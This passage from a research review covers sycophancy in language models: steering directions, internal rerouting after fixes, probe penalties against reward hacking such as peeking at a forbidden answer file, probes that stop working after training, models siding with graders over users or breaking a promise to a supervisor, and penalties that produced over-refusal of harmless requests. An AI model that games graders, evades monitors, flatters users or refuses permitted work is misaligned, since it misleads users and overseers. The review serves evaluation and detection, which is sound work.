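Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) balanced their samples in this way across nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight of short factual claims, such as which country a city is in. The user's claim could be right or wrong, and each kind of response appeared with and without praise. They kept only questions that the model answered reliably when the user gave no opinion, so that agreeing with a false claim would not simply reflect ignorance.

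They looked for directions representing sycophantic agreement with false claims, genuine agreement with true ones, and praise. In their main model, Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers (a cosine similarity of 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The early layers apparently encode agreement in general, and later layers distinguish whether the claim is true. The praise direction stayed separate from both in all layers. Four other models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

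The researchers measured how selective steering was by dividing the change in the targeted behavior by the largest change in either of the other two. The table shows the average ratio across layers.

| Steered direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 23.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 |
| Genuine agreement | 17.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Praise | 22.4 | 11.5 | 36.8 |

These averages can exaggerate the separation, because a layer with almost no side effect gets a very high ratio. The test of praise was also artificial. The model completed a sentence beginning "you are", and a classifier judged whether the completion was flattering. This test would not have detected an increase in how often the model volunteered praise in ordinary answers.

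The researchers also tried reducing sycophantic agreement on a more natural set of 2,451 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Qwen3-30B originally agreed with users' misinformation 49.8% of the time. Subtracting the direction lowered this by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by only 0.2 points, although genuine agreement was already rare. They did not measure praise in this test.

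These results are evidence against a single "please the user" direction that controls all flattery, but they don't rule out a shared cause earlier in the network, such as an inference about what the user wants to hear. It could feed two separate directions, and steering either one would leave the cause and the other direction intact.

An instruction not to agree could still affect such a shared cause, because the model processes the instruction from its first layer onward. Training could link agreement and praise through the reward even without a shared cause.

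Other researchers had already steered sycophancy successfully without separating its forms. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction built from mixed samples overlaps with the directions for several behaviors, as in the second row of the two-number example. A single sycophancy direction can therefore work even if sycophancy has several internal sources.

### Three modes of sycophancy and a few attention heads

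*Gotta Catch them all* compared styles of accommodation rather than agreement and praise. The researchers presented 948 situations involving social pressure to Gemma-2-9B, each under a neutral system prompt and under each of three personas. One persona accommodated people out of warmth, another sought approval through flattery, and the third avoided conflict.

A simple probe on the activations at layer 14 and beyond distinguished the modes perfectly. A language model that saw only the responses picked the right label out of five 57.8% of the time. The personas' different system prompts could have made the probe's task easy, but probes still reached 96.7% when the situations alone induced the modes. Even then, the probes may have picked up differences in how the situations were worded.

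The three modes shared a dominant direction and differed mainly along weaker ones. Adding eight directions for the approval-seeking mode to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the persona's effect on behavior. But removing any one mode's directions from a run with the persona had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer's activations. The removal affected only the last token at one layer, so later layers may have recovered the same information from earlier tokens.

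A direction can therefore be enough to produce a behavior without being necessary for it. This is a more basic problem for steering than the one in the two-number example, because the same behavior, not just a related one, can persist after the direction is removed.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower behavior: giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They trained probes to detect it in two small models and steered the attention heads where the probes worked best. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The table shows the percentage of initially correct TruthfulQA answers that the models abandoned.

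| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

Steering the selected heads worked best, though a random direction produced about a third of the improvement in Llama. On two other sets of questions, steering reduced the rate by 0.9 to 7.6 points. The influential heads attended especially to the user's objection and the model's own apology. Steering with a direction for truthfulness made answers more accurate but did not reduce how often the model abandoned them, so resisting pressure seems to be partly separate from knowing the facts.

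The sample outputs suggest that flattery can persist after a model stops giving in to users' objections. When a user questioned its correct answer about dinosaurs, Gemma originally replied, "You are correct to question me! My apologies," and switched to the wrong answer. After steering, it kept the right answer but still opened with "You are absolutely correct to question me!" Genadi and colleagues did not count such openers, and a few examples don't show how common they were.

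All three studies found internal distinctions, but they differ on how separate the forms of sycophancy are. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement and praise were nearly perpendicular, whereas the three modes in *Gotta Catch them all* had a strong direction in common, even though one involved flattery. This may be because all three personas in *Gotta Catch them all* were designed to be accommodating, while Vennemeyer and colleagues varied praise independently of agreement.

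Pushing a component's activations in one direction can change a behavior even if the model doesn't need that component to produce it. So Genadi and colleagues' finding that a few heads gave good control over caving is compatible with the result in *Gotta Catch them all*, where disabling the most important heads for the warm mode had less than 5% of the layer's total effect.

### When steering one trait changes another

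If two behaviors have nearly perpendicular directions, that is weak evidence that they are independent. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about 50 behaviors in each of three small models and had another model score the responses for 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, and the strongest exceeded 1 point. Steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

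The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in the side effects that steering one behavior had on another. Some effects changed sign depending on which behavior the researchers steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity can predict this difference, because it gives the same value whichever behavior is steered. Vennemeyer and colleagues' direct steering tests are therefore better evidence of separation between behaviors than the angles they measured.

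Most side effects had little to do with replacing a suppressed behavior. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. A model scored the behaviors, and when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 of them without seeing the model's scores, the two sets of ratings agreed closely enough to meet the study's standard for only four.

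### Why other components seem to compensate

When researchers disable part of a network, other parts often seem to take over some of its work, an effect called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this compensation is mostly the release of an opposing influence that was already there.

Researchers asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the score difference between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers gradually changed these neurons' values toward their values for the opposite statement and measured how 81 other units in later layers responded.

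Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Among them, 52 had worked against the main neurons, and they opposed the right verdict less as the main neurons' signal weakened. The other 16 had reinforced the main neurons. With a strong enough intervention, some of the opposing units began to support the right verdict. One neuron in Gemma went from lowering the score difference by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9.

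*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a related pattern in a small Pythia model. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, backup components contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so.

This resembles the worked length-penalty example, where confidence rose because the penalty removed something that had kept it low. If a model's signal for agreement normally inhibited praise, suppressing agreement could increase praise without any further training. No published study appears to have looked for such a connection. The self-repair experiments also concern facts and copying, where the components help produce the same answer, so they show that networks can compensate but not that this happens with flattery.

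### When training finds another internal route

Training gives a network more ways to restore a suppressed behavior, because the weights can change. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simple linear network, if developers block the direction that carries useful information and continue training, the network immediately starts to encode that information along the remaining directions. This happens faster when the information is more useful for the task. In the two-number example, blocking the first number during training could lead earlier layers to write agreement into the second.

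In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found signs of this in a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice, which made 40% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features, to find 20 features that could both cause and reduce the misalignment. In new training runs, they penalized changes in these features toward misalignment.

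After one pass through the data, the strongest penalty reduced misalignment to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. A moderate penalty cut misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of bad training data and increased incoherence only slightly.

Longer training undid much of the benefit. About 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes with a penalty strength of 3,000, compared with 21% after one pass with a weaker penalty of 1,000. The longer runs used a different learning schedule, so the comparison is not exact.

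The researchers searched the retrained model again and found other features at the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalizing these features as well kept misalignment lower. Misalignment disappeared when the researchers replaced that layer's activations with the original model's while the retrained model wrote its answers. These results are consistent with the retrained model using a new internal route to the same behavior. To show that the penalty itself strengthened this route, the researchers would also need to measure these features in a model trained for just as long without a penalty.

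### Penalizing a probe during reinforcement learning

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire also tested a penalty on a probe's reading. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and the exact number was in a file the model was not allowed to open. A correct answer on the first attempt earned 1 point, and later attempts earned slightly less. The task's reward did not discourage opening the file.

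Before training, the researchers built a probe for forbidden file access. During training, they lowered the reward for an attempt when the probe's highest reading was unusually high compared with those for other attempts at the same problem. They tried several versions of the penalty, including one that used a separate, frozen model to read each attempt. They then tested the trained models on chess puzzles, where another forbidden file contained the best move. The table shows percentages of attempts.

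| | Peeking, arithmetic | Solved without peeking, arithmetic | Peeking, chess | Solved without peeking, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 15 | – | 30 | 26 |
| Ordinary training | 100 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Penalty using the model's own activations | Near 0 | 96–98 | At most 0.4 | 48–60 |
| Penalty using a frozen model's activations | Near 0 | 96–98 | At most 0.4 | 71 |

Ordinary training brought peeking to 100% within ten updates, and the penalties nearly eliminated it in about the same time. A penalty based on a random direction did not help, so the probe's information mattered. Discarding attempts that peeked worked in only one of three runs.

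The penalty did not appear to hurt task performance, but the success rate needs careful interpretation because the target was always the lowest number in the range, although the prompt didn't say so. The penalized models probably learned this pattern, which let them find the target without opening the file. Fel and colleagues count this as honest solving, but a developer who wanted the model to handle uncertainty about the target might consider it another shortcut.

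The chess results are more reassuring. The original model didn't peek at the file in 70% of its attempts, and it solved the puzzle in about 37% of those, or 26% of all attempts. The penalized models almost never peeked and solved 48% to 71%, so they were also better at solving puzzles honestly.

The original probe's accuracy after training depended on how training used its score. In some versions, the score only affected which attempts training made more likely. In another, training could also adjust the activations directly to lower the score of the same attempt. The researchers ran a fixed set of the original model's attempts through each trained model and tested the probe on them. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when training could adjust the activations directly, and to between 87% and 90% in the other versions. New probes trained on each model's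 activations were 97% to 98% accurate.

The models therefore still represented forbidden file access, but direct adjustment had changed the representation so much that the old probe no longer detected it. Unlike in the cases of hidden cheating described earlier, the misconduct had almost disappeared. A developer who relied on the old probe would still have trouble noticing if the misconduct came back.

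Fel and colleagues also used an internal penalty to prevent sycophancy in Olmo 3, a family of open models. Olmo 3's usual DPO training made it more likely to change an answer when a user objected, even though a judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples. Removing suspicious examples barely helped, so the researchers penalized the model for relying on a sycophancy direction when learning to prefer one response over another. With the penalty, the model was about as likely to change its answers as before DPO, and it kept nearly all the gains on other benchmarks. The test measured only changed answers, so it doesn't show whether praise also changed.

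The same team found a clearer side effect when it penalized harmfulness. In two chat models, a reward based on a frozen model's activations lowered a measure of harmful answers from about 0.70 to 0.01. But the models also refused more harmless requests, answering only 80% and 86% of them, down from 98%. With much longer training, they produced long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores.

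## How evaluators can detect substitution

To detect substitution, an evaluator has to find a form of the behavior that became more common and show that the fix caused the increase. Developers often test a change to a reward model only on an audit distribution, a set of stored responses, because they can rescore these without training a new chat model. For example, RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two stored responses. Such tests don't detect substitution, because a model trained on the changed reward will write new responses, which form a different set called the policy-induced distribution.

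### What a fixed test set cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on an audit distribution can reliably separate success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every stored response, and adding more features or test questions doesn't help.

Let R be the original reward, R′ the reward after the penalty, Q the true quality of a response and Φ its features. An audit score is any number B that depends only on the joint distribution of R, R′, Q and Φ over the audit responses. For any β above zero, there are four starting models that have the same value on every audit score, although training on R′ leads to success for one, contaminated success for a second, substitution for a third and overcorrection for the fourth.

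The proof constructs such a case. The original reward is the sum of three features, which can stand for length, confidence and correct detail, and quality depends only on detail. The penalty removes length from the reward. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit responses. The starting models differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. Removing length changes the average of another feature by −1/β times that feature's covariance with length, according to the formula for shifts given earlier. The table uses β = 1.

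| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with detail | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The audit responses, both rewards and the true quality are the same in every row, so every audit score is the same too. The outcome depends on correlations in the starting model, and the audit contains no information about them. Confidence falls in two of the rows, but it would rise if the correlation were −0.5 instead of 0.5, and the audit would not change.

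The theorem shows that audit scores can't settle the outcome, but they may still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well each one selected responses, and 0.61 with how well it trained a policy.

The proof also assumes that the audit responses don't come from the starting model. If the developer samples them from the starting model and knows β, they can weight each response by exp(R′/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting model rarely writes.

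### What is enough to separate the outcomes

A second theorem identifies measurements that are sufficient. The evaluator compares a model trained on the changed reward with one trained on the original reward, using responses that each model writes itself:

Δⱼ = average of feature j after training on R′ − average of feature j after training on R

ΔQ = average quality after training on R′ − average quality after training on R

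Off-target drift is the set of Δⱼ values for features the penalty did not target. Evaluators can use these values together with ΔQ to identify which of the six outcomes described earlier occurred.

The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, since Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these same quantities. Its assumptions are hard to meet because the evaluator has to know which features are spurious and measure true quality, which any practical test can only approximate.

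Real differences are never exactly zero, so the evaluator needs a tolerance. Lamparth and colleagues suggest basing it on the standard error at a stated significance level, which usually means about two standard errors. With a tolerance of one standard error, an unchanged feature would seem to have drifted about a third of the time.

The rule uses only the two models' responses, so it does not depend on how the developer produced the second model. Lamparth and colleagues therefore extend the rule to DPO, and an evaluator could make the same comparison when the developer uses an instruction, unlearning or steering instead.

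### Length corrections that passed an audit

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published methods for removing length bias from reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and reward and subtracts it from the scores. The other, by Fein and colleagues (2026), finds a direction in the reward model's activations that separates long responses from short ones and removes that direction. To see the effects in use without training new policies, Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt with a small Llama model and selected the response that each reward model scored highest.

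On a set of general instructions, the curve method reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. These figures pool responses to different prompts, but when a reward model is used to choose a response, it only compares responses to the same prompt. Within each prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

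The table shows the within-prompt correlations and how often a judge preferred the corrected reward model's choices to the original's, after adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, curve method | Win rate, curve method | Correlation, direction method | Win rate, direction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
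| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

With the curve method, two reward models made significantly worse choices than before. The accuracy of the Allen model's choices on math problems also fell, from 71.5% to 67.9%. Neither decline was visible in the pooled correlation.

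The within-prompt correlation was also a poor guide to quality, so evaluators have to measure quality directly. The smallest Skywork model ended up with the strongest bias toward short responses but still had a higher win rate. The Allen model did worse with the direction method, even though its correlation moved closer to zero.

Most of the differences in win rate are small, and the adjustment for length is imperfect. The researchers used the curve method at its standard setting without tuning it for each reward model. Fein and Lamparth worked on both the direction method and the re-test, so an independent comparison would be useful. The re-test measured no feature except length, so it can't show whether the curve method's two failures were substitution or overcorrection.

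Published research has the same gap. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none gave the evidence needed to certify success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the re-test. Twelve reported better quality in the trained or selected responses but did not measure enough of the other features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the fix's effect on the quality of those responses. None measured how much confidence those responses expressed, which is the feature that rose in the length-penalty experiment.

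In one of the surveyed works, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a probe to penalize sycophancy in a reward model, which then chose among candidate pieces of feedback on poems. With one reward model, choosing from more candidates made the feedback more sycophantic, but adding the penalty reversed this trend. They did not report the quality of the chosen feedback or track any other feature, so the result could reflect removal, substitution or overcorrection. The survey doesn't show that such fixes failed, because none of the surveyed works collected the data needed to find out.

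### Tests that can reveal other forms

The simplest addition to an evaluation is a panel of related features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and suggest formatting and hedging as well. They also recommend repeating the test with a second starting model and running the fix at several strengths, to distinguish a fix that is too strong from one that removes useful information. A clean result on all five features supports only the claim that there was no substitution among those five.

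Matched prompts can show whether a behavior survives in a particular context. The evaluator writes two versions of each prompt and includes in one a cue from the fix's training data, such as its template or topic. Researchers used this method to find the bad answers that returned under coding prompts. A comparison model has to receive the same cues, because a cue may change behavior on its own. The test will miss behavior triggered by a cue that the evaluator doesn't think of, and an outside evaluator may not know what the training data looked like.

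Swapping who holds an opinion tests whether a model responds to the person or to the content. An evaluator might present the plan for a bicycle-repair van as the user's own idea, then as a competitor's, and compare the two assessments. ELEPHANT's paired conflicts use the same principle. A swap can also expose overcorrection, since a model that has learned to oppose whoever is asking will judge the user's plan more harshly than the competitor's. The test can't detect flattery that doesn't depend on ownership, because a model that calls both plans brilliant gives matching assessments.

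Developers can also hold some forms of the behavior out of training. For instance, they might train only against agreement with false claims and reserve undeserved praise for the final test. If undeserved praise falls too, that is much better evidence that the behavior was removed than a low score on the trained form. The held-out form no longer provides this evidence once developers adjust the fix to improve its score. If undeserved praise stays level, the result is ambiguous, because the praise may come from a separate habit that the fix had no reason to affect.

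To find forms that nobody has listed, an evaluator can ask another model to describe any differences between replies from before and after the fix. The second model in the experiment with evolving penalties did a similar job during training. Such a search can still miss important features. For example, the automated audit that found ten faults in the Skywork reward model did not cover expressed confidence. Lamparth and colleagues add that a fault found in a reward model is only a candidate until someone measures it in the trained policy's responses, because the policy may never learn to exploit it.

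Evaluators can first test a search method on a model with a known fault. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released such a model, which exploits biases in reward models and conceals that it does. It replicates a model that four teams of people investigated in an earlier auditing exercise. If a search method can't find the fault in this model, its failure to find one in another model is little evidence that the other model has none.

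Probes can detect things that a model doesn't write down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's results on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's activations found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. But a probe shows only that a model represents something, not that the model acts on it. Training can also change the representation so much that an old probe stops working, as the experiment on forbidden files showed, so evaluators should train a new probe on each model they test.

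### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A fix may teach a model to avoid what graders dislike without making it more inclined to meet users' needs. It is hard to tell whether this has happened when graders and users want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, test for it by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader and another party want, so that the two conflict.

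Evaluators first choose a behavior with two alternatives, such as building a Python list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or an explicit loop. They then fine-tune two copies of the model on invented documents, including news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while in the other's the preferences are reversed. Teaching each belief takes about 4,600 documents, which describe what the grader and users want but not how AI models respond.

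Both copies then do the same tasks. If p₁ is the share of comprehensions from the copy that believes the grader wants them, and p₂ is the share from the other copy, the measure is

gap = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₂/(1 − p₂))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms make changes comparable whether the behavior was initially rare or common.

Teaching a belief about only one party did not work. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership would endorse the law and began using comprehensions for that reason. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have a different weakness, because a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognize that it is being tested.

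The researchers checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model rather than to the measurement. Their explanation is plausible because the original model already favored the grader, but the result still makes a small gap hard to interpret.

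They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and the law. Their preferences among the other three parties changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

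Another experiment tested whether the model would choose honesty over finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the work only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
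|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. A test that happened to reward honesty would have made the late version look more honest than the early one.

No one appears to have used this method to study substitution. In a LessWrong discussion of the work, the research team suggested that it could be used for sycophancy but said they had not explored such uses much. An evaluator could teach one copy of a model that graders reward flattery while users want criticism, and teach another copy the reverse. Doing this for models trained with and without a fix would show whether the fix made avoiding flattery depend more on what graders reward.

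If flattery followed the users' wishes instead, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that respects users' preferences would behave the same way as one that panders to them. Evaluators also need permission to fine-tune the model to use this method, and in some tasks the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them.

### A protocol for flattery

Suppose a developer has used a reward penalty to stop an assistant from agreeing with false claims and wants to know whether the assistant now flatters users instead. The numbers in this example are invented.

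1. The developer trains six control models and six treated models from the same starting model. Both groups get the same prompts, number of steps and random seeds, and only the treated group gets the penalty.
2. The evaluator writes 600 new prompts in which users describe plans. Some users state a false claim, some rely on one without stating it, and some are right. In some conversations, the user objects to the assistant's answer. A marked subset resembles the penalty's training data.
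3. Before seeing any replies, the evaluator chooses five forms of sycophancy to count and decides that a change of less than 5 percentage points is too small to matter.
4. Judges score each form separately, without knowing which model wrote a reply. They include people and a language model from another developer.
5. Experts who don't know what the study is about rate the quality of the advice from 0 to 100.
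6. The evaluator subtracts the control group's average from the treated group's and calculates intervals by repeatedly resampling both the models and the prompts.

With four untargeted forms, the evaluator uses a 98.75% interval for each, so the chance that at least one interval misses the true difference is at most about 5%. All results except advice quality are percentages.

| Measure | Starting model | Control | Treated | Treated − control (interval) |
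|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a false claim (targeted) | 42 | 44 | 12 | −32 (−38 to −26) |
| Caving under pushback | 35 | 36 | 35 | −1 (−4 to +2) |
| Undeserved praise of the work | 15 | 19 | 20 | +1 (−2 to +4) |
| Undeserved praise of the person | 8 | 9 | 21 | +12 (+7 to +17) |
| Silent acceptance of a false premise | 50 | 51 | 55 | +4 (−1 to +9) |
| Agreement with a correct claim | 95 | 95 | 94 | −1 (−3 to +1) |
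| Quality of advice | 61 | 61 | 68 | +7 (+4 to +10) |

A measure counts as rising if its whole interval is above zero and the estimated increase is at least 5 points. It counts as falling if the reverse is true, and as level if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. Anything else is unclear. Provided that the targeted form has fallen, the evaluator then applies this rule:

- **Substitution:** at least one other form rises.
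- **Persistence:** no other form rises or is unclear, and at least one is level.
- **Removal:** every other form falls, while agreement with correct claims and the quality of advice do not.
- **Overcorrection:** agreement with correct claims or the quality of advice falls. This label can accompany substitution or persistence.

An evaluator needs more data if an unclear result could change the label. Here the change in silent acceptance is unclear, but the label is substitution either way because praise of the person has risen by 12 points. There is no sign of overcorrection.

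Praise of the work rose from 15% in the starting model to 20% in the treated models, but it also rose to 19% in the control models, so continued training explains nearly all of the increase. Without the control group, evaluators could have mistaken this praise for a second substitute.

The penalty also improved the advice, so this would count as a contaminated success in Lamparth and colleagues' classification. The developer might reasonably keep the penalty and work on the praise next. Because the fix involved reinforcement learning, the result doesn't show that agreement and praise come from one disposition. Repeating the comparison with an instruction not to agree would test that better.

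The number of models matters as much as the number of prompts. With one control model and one treated model, thousands of prompts would produce a narrow interval that applies only to those two models. Even with four models per setting, the length-penalty experiment left the size of the accuracy drop very uncertain. Developers who can't do 12 training runs could use the original and penalized rewards to choose among many sampled replies, as in the re-test of length corrections, though this only approximates the effect of training.

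### Objections to the protocol

No panel can include every form that sycophancy might take. For example, the assistant could start leaving out awkward caveats without changing any of the five counts. The main protection is the quality measure, which can detect harm from a form that nobody has named. But it has to cover the right abilities, since a multiple-choice test alone would have missed the damage in the length-penalty experiment. An open-ended search can suggest forms to add. The evaluator should then test these on new prompts, because the replies that suggested a form will tend to overstate how common it is.

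The judges may share the bias under study. A language model trained on similar human preferences might not rate a compliment as excessive. Human judges have related weaknesses. Hosking and colleagues (2024), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text. But a bias that affects both groups of replies equally will mostly cancel out when the groups are compared.

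The greater danger is a judge who treats the two groups differently. For instance, open agreement might distract the judge from a compliment in the same reply. If a judge noticed 70% of the compliments in control replies and 90% in treated ones, a true rate of 20% in both groups would appear as 14% and 18%. The evaluator can check for this by adding known compliments to replies from both groups and counting how many the judge finds. Using plans with errors that anyone can verify, such as a schedule that requires 19 hours of work a day, also makes the quality ratings depend less on taste.

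A model may behave well because it recognizes a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that sided with users or developers because they identified a stated grader preference as a trap. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted code in the style that users wanted. If the control and treated models recognize tests equally often, comparing them is still informative about behavior in tests, though the result may not hold in ordinary use. The comparison is least reliable when the fix teaches the model to recognize tests, which could happen if the training examples look like the evaluation. Prompts adapted from real conversations reduce this risk. Teaching beliefs through documents avoids stating the grader's preference in the prompt, but the later tasks can still look like tests.

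If evaluators measure enough features, some will appear to increase by chance. With 20 independent features and a 2.5% chance of a false increase in each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Lamparth and colleagues choose not to correct for the number of features, because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution. That is sensible for a first screening, but before reaching a final verdict, an evaluator who finds an unexpected increase should name that one feature in advance and measure it again, with newly trained models and prompts not used in the first test.
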